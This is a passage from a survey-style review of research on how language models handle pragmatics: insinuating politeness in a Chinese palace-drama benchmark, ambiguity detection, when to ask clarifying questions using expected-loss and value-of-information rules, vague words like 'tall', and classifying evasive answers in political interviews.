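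1. Taken literally, the remark is kind, and a pregnancy is a normal occasion for it.
2. "Truly blessed" would have been enough. The speaker adds how quickly it happened, which a congratulation doesn't need.
3. Everyone in the hall knows that the Emperor has hardly visited Fucha.
4. With so few visits, a quick pregnancy is a surprising piece of luck, and someone who draws attention to it may be suggesting another explanation.
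5. The speaker is therefore asking, without asking, whether the child is the Emperor's.

Step 3 is shared knowledge, and without it the remark is just a warm wish. But shared knowledge isn't enough. The Empress understands the insult and can't smile, while a less astute consort who knows the same facts hears sincere praise. Unlike an ironic speaker, this speaker can be content if only some of her listeners understand her, and if accused, she can say she was congratulating Fucha.

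The benchmark has four kinds of task that follow from this:

- choose the speaker's true intention from four options
- choose what one named listener privately concludes, also from four options
- describe in free text how each listener present reacts
- classify the remark as genuine politeness, mock politeness or open impoliteness

The prompt cuts off the dialogue before the consequences reveal the answer. It also lists each character present, with their rank and a one-line description.

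Kang and colleagues based the answers on 47 hours of video commentary by a dedicated analyst of the drama. A language model turned the commentary into structured notes, and another automated pass checked and repaired them. The researchers discarded multiple-choice items that a model could solve from the options alone. A second source, nearly always an English-language podcast about the show, supports about two thirds of the items. The answers therefore mostly reflect one analyst's interpretation of what the characters meant. The analyst is probably a good reader, but the benchmark has no human scores to show how often other viewers would agree.

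Kang and colleagues tested 34 models, including a small one they had trained on part of the benchmark. The table shows the results, in percent, for six of them on the 791 public items.

| Model | Speaker's intention | One listener's conclusion | Every listener's reaction | Type of politeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 89.6 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5 | 78.8 | 53.3 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
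| Kimi K3 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 77.4 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.2 | 58.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 59.4 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 32.1 | 34.2 |

GPT-6 Astra was best overall, and its weakest result was 58.4% for describing every listener's reaction. Kang and colleagues conclude that predicting listeners' reactions remains difficult. That may be so, but the percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model can guess on the other three tasks. If a model knows the answer to some items and picks at random among $k$ options on the rest, then a score of $p$ means that it knows a share

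$$\frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

For GPT-6 Astra this gives 64% on the speaker's intention, 73% on one listener's conclusion and 84% on the type of politeness. The gap to 58.4% is then much smaller, only about 6 points for the speaker's intention. GPT-6 Astra was also better at choosing what a listener concluded than what the speaker intended, so it doesn't seem particularly weak at tracking listeners. In free text, the model must also cover every listener. Another model, Qwen3.8-Max, grades the description and gives full marks only if it agrees with the analyst about whether the listener understood and whether she hits back or gives in, which partly requires guessing what happens next.

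DeepSeek V4 Pro is a better example of a model that has trouble judging what listeners conclude. It had the highest score of all on the speaker's intention but scored 17 points lower on the listener's conclusion, so it often recognized the insult without working out who else had recognized it.

The items also reward suspicion, since on a held-out set with 216 multiple-choice items the speaker's feelings matched her words in only 53 cases.

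### Does the scene help?

On those 216 items, Kang and colleagues varied how much the prompt contained. The table shows the percentage of right answers for two models.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 44.0 | 62.0 |
| Full scene | 40.7 | 65.7 |
| Full scene and expert commentary | 60.6 | 85.2 |

The full scene made surprisingly little difference, even though this kind of remark is supposed to depend on context. Gemma gained 3.7 points, or eight items, and Qwen3-8B lost 3.3. Both changes could be noise, since repeated runs of Qwen3-8B gave scores between 34% and 42%.

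The commentary raised both scores a lot, but this isn't an effect of context in the same sense, because the commentary is the analyst's explanation of the line in question, including what the speaker intended and how the listeners understood it. A model that gets it only has to match the explanation to an option. Gemma still got about 15% of the items wrong, so some items may have faulty answers or ask about something the commentary doesn't cover.

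The scene may have added so little partly because models already knew the drama, *Empresses in the Palace*, which is famous and widely written about. To test this, Kang and colleagues replaced the characters' names throughout 508 of the public multiple-choice items and left the dialogue, ranks and relationships unchanged. They did this twice, with different sets of names.

Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.9% to an average of 58.2%, and its scores with the two sets of names were almost identical. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell less, from 61.8% to 58.3%, so Qwen3.8-Max's 6-point lead disappeared. Two smaller Qwen models each lost just under 4 points, while the small model that Kang and colleagues had trained on part of the benchmark stayed at about 64%.

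Recognising the characters can give a model legitimate context. The women in the hall know each other's histories, and a one-line description can't replace that background. But the model may also have memorised what happens in later episodes, or what a fan wrote about this exact line, and then it isn't inferring anything. The renaming test can't separate these possibilities. It may also understate how much the models have memorised, because the dialogue is still recognisable under new names. Kang and colleagues didn't rename the characters for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.7 Flash, so it's unclear how much of the two highest scores comes from familiarity with the show.

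## Ambiguity: choosing between readings or asking

The consort who congratulates her pregnant rival chooses a sentence with two readings and wants some listeners to notice both. Most ambiguity is unintentional. The speaker means one thing and doesn't notice that the words also fit another, so the listener has to choose.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Sometimes one word has two senses. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, give the example of Xiao Ming, who admires a beautiful *dujuan* on a branch in a park. The Chinese word means both "cuckoo" and "azalea". Other sentences have clear words but two possible structures. A customer who tells a shop's chatbot to "return the phone and computer accessories I purchased last month" may want to return a phone and some computer accessories, or accessories for both devices.

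A speaker's purpose can also be unclear when the words and structure are clear. "Shall I call you a taxi?" may be an offer or a hint to leave, and a nurse who asks a patient "Can you close the window?" may be making a request or checking whether he can. SI-Bench's ambiguity category mostly covers this kind of ambiguity, because its annotators looked for conflicting intentions.

Speakers can also use ambiguity on purpose, to avoid committing themselves. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes speakers who intend two senses of a word but can still deny one of them. It draws on the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, who distinguishes what speaker and listener both believe from what the speaker is officially committed to. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) quotes the political claim "When President Obama was elected, the market crashed."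 The speaker is officially committed only to the two events happening at about the same time, though many listeners will hear that one caused the other. A politician challenged on the causal claim can reply that they were only talking about timing.

A request can also be incomplete without being ambiguous. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), an ambiguous request leaves open which problem the user wants solved, while an underspecified one states the problem but leaves out a fact needed to solve it. For example, "Book a flight to London" is clear enough but leaves out the budget. A model needs to ask a different question in each case, but it faces the same decision about whether to ask.

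Take the customer with the phone and the accessories. A good assistant would go through something like this:

1. Notice that "phone" may be a thing to return or may only describe the accessories.
2. Weigh the two readings by context. If the customer bought a phone case and a keyboard last month but no phone, only one reading fits.
3. If both still fit, choose the safer one, deal with each in turn, or ask.

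Covering each reading works better for questions than for actions. An assistant can answer "Who played Annie?" by naming the actress in each film version, but if a request could mean either returning a phone or not returning it, the assistant has to choose one or ask.

### Noticing that there are several readings

Liu and colleagues built AmbiEnt, an early test of whether models notice ambiguity. Each of its 1,645 English items pairs two sentences, and the reader decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. An ambiguous item has more than one right answer. One pair is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and "The cat was not hit by a car." If "I'm afraid" means "I'm sorry to say", the second sentence is false. If it means "I'm worried that", the second sentence could be true or false. About 35% of the items are ambiguous, and the dataset gives a clear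 rewrite of each of their readings.

Nine people gave each ambiguous item a single label, and their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.12). When they labelled the clear rewrites instead, agreement rose to 0.67. Much of their apparent disagreement about the answers came from choosing different readings, and the same may be true of SI-Bench's annotators.

Judges accepted the rewrites by GPT-4, the strongest model tested, for 32% of ambiguous items, compared with about 90% for the dataset's own. Linguistics students wrote most of those and the researchers checked them, so the 90% isn't what an ordinary reader would score. The 32% comes from only 50 items. In a second test, GPT-4 had to say whether statements such as "This may mean X" and "This can only mean X" were true. It got 63% right, where guessing would get 50%. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it agreed that the sentence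 could mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second. A model with a strong tendency to answer "true" would contradict itself in the same way, so the result may reflect response bias as well as a poor grasp of ambiguity.

The Chinese benchmark by Wu and colleagues has about 900 ambiguous sentences of nine types, each with clear rewrites. They tested eight open models on it, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest. DeepSeek-R1 was best at telling ambiguous sentences from clear ones, with a macro-F1 of 62.6 out of 100. Qwen3-235B scored 43.1, lower than the smaller Qwen models. The two reasoning models often called clear sentences ambiguous.

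A much smaller classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on the data reached 91.8. But its inputs included sentence length, and people often clarify a sentence by adding words. The classifier may therefore have learned partly that longer sentences are clear, just as a sarcasm detector can gain accuracy from the length of a post.

The other task was to explain what the sentences mean. Here the models found only 27% to 40% of the meanings that the annotators had listed, and telling them that a sentence was ambiguous hardly helped. Wu and colleagues conclude that models told to look for several meanings overthink and come up with far-fetched ones, but their scores suggest something else. If $R$ is the share of listed meanings that a model finds and $P$ the share of its own meanings that are on the list, then $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, and so

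$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}.$$

For DeepSeek-R1, $R = 0.397$ and $F_1 = 0.555$ imply a precision of about 0.92, assuming that the researchers pooled all the sentences. Nearly all the meanings the model offered were on the list, but it offered only about one per sentence.

None of the eight models gave the complete set of meanings for even one sentence. It would be odd for a reasoning model to give only one meaning when told that there are several, so a problem with the prompt or the scoring seems more likely than all eight models being unable to do the task.

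Models may also detect more ambiguity than their answers reveal. *Trick or Neat* (2025) reports that simple classifiers can reliably pick out ambiguous sentences from a model's internal activations. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a similar gap in behaviour. It tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions people had typed into a search engine, 575 of them ambiguous, like "Who played Annie?" Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, but they nearly always answered when the prompt simply contained the question. Even the Claude models, which asked the most, asked a clarifying question in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less.

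The description "knowing but not showing" needs two qualifications. Most of the models also called many of the clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at spotting ambiguous questions came from a readiness to say "ambiguous". The study also counts a reply as an answer whether it lists the actress for each film or names only one. The high rate of answering therefore includes some replies that dealt with the ambiguity well, and Su and Cardie don't report how many.

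### Weighing the readings by context

In *VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), the context needed to interpret a remark is in a picture. Each of the 1,677 items has a scene from a film or a first-person video, an indirect remark to someone in the scene, and four possible intentions. GPT-4o wrote the remarks, and people rated and filtered them. In one item, the speaker may want the listener to admire a decorated motorcycle, play spot the difference, move a car out of a disabled parking space, or move it away from a fire hydrant. Choosing between the last two requires looking at the picture.

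On the film scenes, GPT-4o chose correctly 46% of the time from the remark alone, 70% with a caption it had written for the picture, and 65% with the picture itself. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 30%, 56% and 74% in the same three conditions. Both models clearly used the context. But on a sample of 400 items, people scored 94%, while the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 72%.

Each wrong option reflects a different kind of mistake. One takes the remark literally, another fits an invented scene, and the third names an object that isn't in the picture. Literal readings were the most common mistake overall. Without the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 11%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been drawn to wrong answers. Nam and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface-level text. This conclusion fits the smaller open models better than GPT-4o, which made 63 literal errors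 on the 400 items and 88 errors about what was in the scene.

Like READI, VAGUE contains only disguised requests, so it can show when models miss a hidden request but not when they find one in a literal statement. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably much better at processing images.

### When a question is worth its cost

If the context doesn't settle the matter, the listener can guess or ask. Let $p$ be the chance that his best guess is wrong, $L$ what he loses by being wrong, and $c$ the cost of a question in time and annoyance. If he can count on a useful answer, he should ask when

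$$pL > c.$$

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses two examples to show when to guess and when to ask. In the first, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with two closed cabinets. If opening the wrong one wastes 4 seconds and asking takes 5, the expected loss from guessing is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ seconds, so it's better to open one. In the second, someone is told to break down a door with a sledgehammer, and there is more than one door. If replacing the wrong door takes five hours of work, or 18,000 seconds, then even a 1% chance of error has an expected loss of 180 seconds, so it's clearly better to ask.

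The best guess isn't always the likeliest reading. Say that the shop's chatbot thinks there is a 70% chance that the customer wants to return the phone. Returning a phone that he wanted to keep would cost him 100 units of trouble, while failing to return one he wanted rid of would cost 10, because he can simply ask again. Then the expected losses are

- $0.3 \times 100 = 30$ for returning the phone
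- $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ for returning only the accessories

If the chatbot can't ask, it should therefore leave the phone alone, even though it thinks the customer probably wants to return it. If it can ask, it should do so when a question costs less than 7.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form. If $V(b)$ is the value of the best action given the current beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ are the beliefs after the answer $y$, then a question $q$ is worth

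$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b),$$

and the agent should ask if this is more than $c$. In the phone example, $V(b) = -7$, and a clear answer brings the loss down to 0, so the question is worth 7. A question is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead to the same action. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds this into a benchmark, in which a solver calculates how much worse an agent's plan gets if a particular fact stays hidden. Some of the hidden facts make no difference to the plan, so an agent gains nothing by asking about them.

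The rule also explains why "ask when you are less than 90% sure" is bad advice. One task used by Dong and colleagues mixes guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. If asking a question loses 0.1 points and reveals the right answer, asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10% for the animal and above 1% for the disease. Agents that applied the rule, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They estimated their own probabilities, though, so an agent that is wrongly certain will not ask.

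People roughly follow the rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 118 people to rate how likely they were to act or ask, on a scale of 0 to 100. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two or so possibilities instead of one, but didn't rise further when there were more. Higher stakes added only 4 or 5 points. In another experiment, people played a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. When they didn't know what sort of drink the customer wanted, they tended to list everything if the list was short and to ask if it was long. So a speaker can also cover every reading, though this makes the answer longer.

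### A reliable speaker and an unreliable one

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn when they can trust their guesses. The model builds structures out of coloured blocks on instructions from two speakers, Pia and Lisa, who each give 20. In 12 of the 20, the speaker leaves out the colour or the number of blocks, as in "Build a yellow stack to the right of the green one." Here the natural inference is that the new stack is as high as the last one. Such inferences are always right with Pia but right in only 4 of the 12 cases with Lisa, and the model finds out after each attempt what she wanted.

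In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.28 points lower, and Claude Opus 4.5's were only 0.1 points lower. All three models' ratings stayed high for complete instructions from both speakers, so the models distinguished to some extent between what Lisa said, which was reliable, and what she left out, which was not.

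In the second experiment, the model could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. Being wrong instead of right costs 20 points, so asking pays when

$$p \times 20 > 5,$$

that is, above a 25% chance of error. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026), which describes a builder for the same task, derives the same threshold. Its rules for guessing a missing number of blocks are right about 65% of the time, so a guess has an expected cost of $0.35 \times 20 = 7$ points and the builder asks. With Pia, a good reader should never ask, because the inference always works. With Lisa it fails two times out of three, so he should ask about every gap as soon as he has understood what she is like.

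The table shows what the models did and their total scores, calculated from their accuracy and the questions they asked, assuming the accuracy covers all 40 instructions. The last three rows show strategies for a builder who makes no mistakes of his own.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
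| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Always infers, never asks | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every gap | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT-5.1 had distinguished the speakers best in its confidence ratings, but it asked Lisa no questions. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every gap. It built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but probably scored fewer points, because about half of its questions went to Pia, whom it could have trusted. All three models probably scored lower than a careful builder would by following the context and never asking.

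Asking a question carries a large penalty, half of what a correct structure earns, and this made the models ask less. In a pilot without the penalty, they asked about almost every incomplete instruction. But they did not distinguish between the speakers. In an earlier study with the same instructions, people asked Lisa a question in 37% of trials and Pia in 27.5%, even though nobody answered. These figures exclude the half of the participants who never asked anything, so the human comparison is less clear than it looks.

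The confidence ratings and the questions also come from separate runs, so asking for a rating may have prompted the inference, as it may have in CAPRI.

### Do current models ask?

Newer models usually guess too, though how often they ask depends heavily on the set-up. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a helper tells the model which puzzle piece to place. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in 6.2% of turns when the pieces were images and in 8.8% when they were text, too rarely to tell whether it asked at the right moments. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it. The first question typically came almost halfway through the work, when a wrong guess might already have wasted much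 of what had been done.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ambiguous instructions with missing ones. It rewrote each of 48 computer tasks in six ways, making the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or absent. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted the tasks in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context. The table shows how often they finished the task without breaking a rule.

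| What is unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Rules | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The zero means little, because an agent can't be expected to follow a rule that nobody told it. An ambiguous goal cut success by two thirds, yet in three of the harnesses the agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with unclear instructions. In the fourth, they asked in 26.6%. How often they asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so no single rate describes a model.

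The researchers also estimated how much success would have risen if someone had fully answered the agents' questions. The estimated gain was 24 points when the goal was missing but only 7 when it was ambiguous, probably because an agent without a goal can hardly start, so it asks, while an agent with an ambiguous goal can act on a plausible reading.

Research agents, which search the web and write reports, behave similarly. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions, such as by replacing the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers". GPT-5.4 and two smaller agents mostly gave no sign of noticing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that gave no sign of noticing. The agents probably stated assumptions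 for the questions whose missing details were hardest to guess, so this doesn't show that stating one is harmful.

There is less evidence on whether agents weigh the stakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents such as Claude Code and Codex, varying how clearly an instruction identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets led the agents to act on the wrong thing, and cues about damage had only a weak effect. The agents gave too little weight to $L$ in the rule.

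Asking more questions would not fix this by itself, and a high rate of asking is hard to interpret unless the test also includes clear instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to ask for clarification did so for 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases.

A model that asks must also ask the right question. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, lists ways asking can go wrong, including asking about the wrong part of the task and failing to use the answer. Wu and colleagues give an example of the first error, in which a Chinese sentence leaves open which of two people cried. The model correctly identifies the sentence as ambiguous but then asks why the person was crying.

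## Vagueness: words without a sharp boundary, and evasive answers

The best reading of a vague word such as "soon", "tall" or "a few" is a range, which shifts with the situation. An ambiguous word has an intended sense, so a clarifying question can resolve it. If a shop's chatbot asks a customer whether he wants to return his phone or only the accessories, his answer settles the matter. A question helps less with a vague word. If a host says the evening will end "fairly soon", a guest can ask how soon, but the host may have no particular time in mind.

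### Where "tall" begins

The threshold account treats "tall" as taller than some uncertain height $t$. The earlier example, with $t$ centred on 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, could describe men in general. The curve shifts with the comparison group. For professional basketball players it might centre on 205 cm, with the same standard deviation, so for a player of height $x$,

$$P(\text{tall for a player}) = \Phi\left(\frac{x-205}{5}\right).$$

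The table shows the chance that "tall" applies in each group.

| Height | Tall for a man | Tall for a player |
|---|---|---|
| 180 cm | 50% | almost 0% |
| 190 cm | 98% | 0.1% |
| 200 cm | almost 100% | 16% |
| 210 cm | almost 100% | 84% |

A basketball player who is 200 cm tall is a tall man but probably not a tall player. Among men in general, the chance that the boundary for "tall" lies between 180 and 181 cm is only 8%, so it is very likely true that if a man of 181 cm is tall, a man of 180 cm is too. Repeating this reasoning for thirty steps of one centimetre can still lead to calling a short man tall, because the small chances of error add up.

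A listener who doesn't know the man's height can work backwards from the word with Bayes' rule:

$$P(x \mid \text{tall}) \propto P(\text{tall} \mid x)\,P(x).$$

If men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7, then "he's tall" raises the listener's estimate from 175 to about 182 cm, give or take 5. If players average 199 cm with a standard deviation of 8, "he's tall for a player" raises it from 199 to about 207 cm, again give or take 5. In both cases the listener learns something about his height but is left with a range.

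Words for quantity, time and probability also have thresholds that shift with context. "A few people" may mean three in a lift and three hundred in a stadium. A doctor might call a 20% risk of a stroke quite likely, though hardly anyone would say that about a 20% chance of rain. A fair test of a model should therefore compare its range of readings with people's, not just mark each answer right or wrong.

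### "Few" and "evening" in CAPRI

CAPRI, the dataset that tests whether models adapt their answers to a user's country, includes 1,320 conversations in which the model chooses a vague word as its answer. In 720 of them, the user asks what time a clock shows, and the choices are "morning", "noon", "afternoon", "evening" and "night". In the other 600, the user asks about a quantity, such as the eggs in a basket, and the choices are "few", "some", "half", "most" and "almost all". CAPRI doesn't cover probability words such as "likely".

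These questions have no correct answer, and Miao and colleagues collected no human answers to them, so the results can't show whether models use the words as people do. The researchers measured how often a model's answer changed when they added cues about the user's country to a neutral conversation. They reason that answers should change least for the country whose habits the model follows by default. The table shows how many of 132 answers changed when the user added "I am from [country]". I converted the published percentages into counts.

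| Country | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemma-4-31B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| China | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Israel | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Brazil | 3 | 9 | 8 |

Miao and colleagues note that Qwen's default is closest to China, which would fit its Chinese developer. But Israel is just as close, and the gap between China and the United States is three answers. The margin of error for a single country is about 4.3 points, or nearly six answers, so the researchers rightly treat these figures as trends, not a ranking. A low count is also hard to interpret, because the model may share the country's habits or may ignore the country.

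Even knowing every local habit would change few of a model's answers. If evening began an hour later in one country than in another, the answer would differ for only one of ten clock times spaced an hour apart.

Gemini's answers to ten such clocks, from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m., suggest that it was reacting to something other than the country. After one cue, it switched from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, and after two cues it moved the boundary between noon and afternoon for seven. These shifts went in the same direction regardless of country.

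Some changes in the answers may have nothing to do with vague boundaries. Gemini described a basket of eggs as "some", then as "half" after the user said he was from China, and it's hard to see what the eggs would be half of. Qwen changed its answer for one clock from "morning" to "afternoon" when the user was called Michael and mentioned basketball. An ordinary clock face doesn't show whether it is before or after noon, so Qwen may have been resolving an ambiguity.

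### A clue for a point on a scale

The party game Wavelength allows a direct comparison between language models and people. One player sees a point on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and another player guesses the point. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) turns the game into a test with 100 items, two points for each of 50 pairs of opposites. In one item, hot is at 0, cold is at 100 and the target is 70. The clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. Many of the clues are nouns, but as with vague adjectives, the listener has to choose a comparison group and settle on a range. Whether jeans are long, for example, depends on whether the comparison is with other trousers or with all clothes.

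The researchers collected 40 human guesses for each clue and compared their average with a model's average. Large models did about as well as people. The average human guess was 9.0 points from the target, compared with 9.9 for Qwen3-32B and 8.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. People probably had a slight advantage, because the researchers used 15 of the 40 guesses to pick the best clue for each item.

The spread of the guesses differed more. Models' guesses were usually too concentrated. Even when Qwen3-32B reasoned first and considered alternative clues, its guesses would have had to move by about 12 points on average to match people's. Some of this difference is expected, because the human guesses came from 40 people who disagree about what counts as cold, while the model is one system, and one person asked 40 times would also be more consistent. Still, a model that puts "early winter" at almost the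 same point every time treats a range as a precise value. If it does the same with "soon" or "likely", its interpretation will be more precise than what the speaker said.

The researchers also had models give the clues. One method came from the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a speaker chooses words by imagining how a listener will take them. The model first proposes a set of clues. It then weights each clue $u$ for a target $s$ by

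$$P(u \mid s) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid s) \times P_{\text{listener}}(s \mid u).$$

Suppose a model is given a target of 70 on a scale from hot to cold, and proposes "refrigerator" 60% of the time and "early winter" 40% of the time. If a listener would guess 70 with probability 0.10 after "refrigerator" and 0.45 after "early winter", multiplying these probabilities gives weights of $0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.06$ and $0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.18$. Choosing in proportion to these weights, the model picks "early winter" three times out of four.

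The table shows how far listeners' guesses were from the target, in points, for clues from Qwen3-32B and from people.

| Listener | Model, directly | Model, imagining a listener | Model, reasoning first and imagining a listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

Imagining a listener helped with all three, but most when the listener was the same model. Qwen3-32B interpreted its own best clues more accurately than people's clues, while human listeners did better with clues from people. For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, the model proposed "jeans" when answering directly, which people placed at 84. When imagining a listener, it proposed "novella", which they placed at 49. They placed a person's clue, "Hollywood movie", at 59. The comparison favours people somewhat,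 since each of their clues was the best of six as judged by human listeners.

### When every clear answer has a cost

Vague words also suit speakers who don't want to commit themselves. If the host says "fairly soon" and the evening is still going at half past two, nobody can prove that she broke her word. According to the theory of equivocation, developed by the psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues, people give unclear answers when every clear answer would have bad consequences and they still have to say something. If the guest asks, "Am I keeping you up?", the host says that it has been a long week, because a yes would hurt him and a no would prolong the evening.

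According to this theory, people give evasive answers because of their situation, not because they are evasive by character. *A Situational Explanation of Discourse* (Bavelas, Black and colleagues, 1986) describes an experiment in which students imagined being members of parliament. A reporter asked which of two routes they preferred for a new highway. Some students were told that voters were evenly split and that both routes had drawbacks, and they wrote vague answers that didn't address the question. Others were told that one route was clearly better and that voters favoured it, and they answered plainly.

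The researchers then tried real politicians. At the 1984 convention of Canada's Liberal Party, an interviewer asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the leading candidate. Turner's supporters could simply say yes. Supporters of his rival Jean Chrétien had a problem, because a yes would help Turner and a no would be disloyal to the party. Judges scored the answers on four dimensions:

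- sender, whether the answer is the speaker's own opinion
- content, how clear the answer is
- receiver, whether the speaker addresses the person who asked
- context, whether the answer is a direct reply to the question

Chrétien's supporters took longer to start answering, 1.8 seconds on average against 0.75. Their answers were less direct and less clearly their own opinion, but the judges found no significant difference in how clear the content was. One supporter said "We could win, yes", which is easy to understand but leaves out the name in the question. An evasive answer may contain no vague words, so a reader who looks only for vague words will miss some evasions.

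The study has only 12 answers, and the one that the judges rated most evasive begins "Ah no. I really don't." That delegate said exactly what they thought and then talked at length about Alberta. Leaving this answer out reduces the gap between the two groups by about a quarter. The researchers conclude that such a conflict is both sufficient and necessary for an unclear answer, but 12 answers can't establish that it is necessary.

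Later work on political interviews supports the main idea. *Equivocation and the rhetoric of modernization* (2000) examined five television interviews with Tony Blair during the 1997 British election campaign, and found that he equivocated on questions about modernising his party that created a conflict and answered those that didn't. The association was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match, though this depends on how the analysts decided which questions created a conflict.

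Feldman, Kinoshita and Bull (2015), in *Culture or Communicative Conflict?*, analysed 194 Japanese television interviews. Politicians equivocated more than other guests, and parties equivocated more in government than in opposition. A fixed character trait would not explain why the same parties changed with office. But Feldman and colleagues also criticise the original theory for ignoring cultural norms. Japanese politicians distinguish *honne*, what they really think, from *tatemae*, the official position they are expected to present in public, so they may answer even a harmless question vaguely out of convention.

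If the theory is right, an unclear answer suggests that the speaker saw a drawback in every clear answer. A listener can't tell from it which clear answer would have been true.

### Telling an answer from an evasion

*Answers and evasions* (Clayman, 2001) describes how people in news interviews sometimes resist a question openly and try to limit the damage, and sometimes resist it covertly and try to make their resistance less noticeable. Covert resistance should be harder for a model to detect.

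*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to do this automatically. The training data, first published in 2024, come from 287 interviews with four US presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the researchers had ChatGPT split the interviews into 3,445 pairs of a single question and its answer. Three trained annotators checked the pairs and sorted the answers into nine types, grouped into three classes. The table uses the grouping in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), with invented answers to "Will you raise taxes?"

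| Class | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "No." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "I signed a pledge, and I keep my promises." |
| Ambivalent | General | "We'll do what's right for the economy." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "Not on incomes." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Let me tell you about our new hospitals." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "The last government raised them, and people are still paying." |
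| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I won't discuss the budget today." |
| Clear non-reply | Claiming ignorance | "I don't know yet." |
| Clear non-reply | Asking for clarification | "Do you mean income tax?" |

The annotators almost always agreed on whether an answer was a clear reply or a clear non-reply, with a kappa of 0.97. Kappa was only 0.65 to 0.71 when one of the two classes was ambivalent, and 0.43 for distinguishing general from implicit answers. The labels describe what an answer does, not why, and Thomas and colleagues warn against treating them as a verdict on a president's honesty.

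The researchers prepared 237 new pairs for the competition. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that the best of 41 teams reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the three classes and that the median was 0.72. On the nine types, the best score was 0.68. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that 59% of the training answers are ambivalent. With that proportion, a system that always answered "ambivalent" would have an F1 of 0.74 on that class and 0 on the other two, for a macro-F1 of about 0.25.

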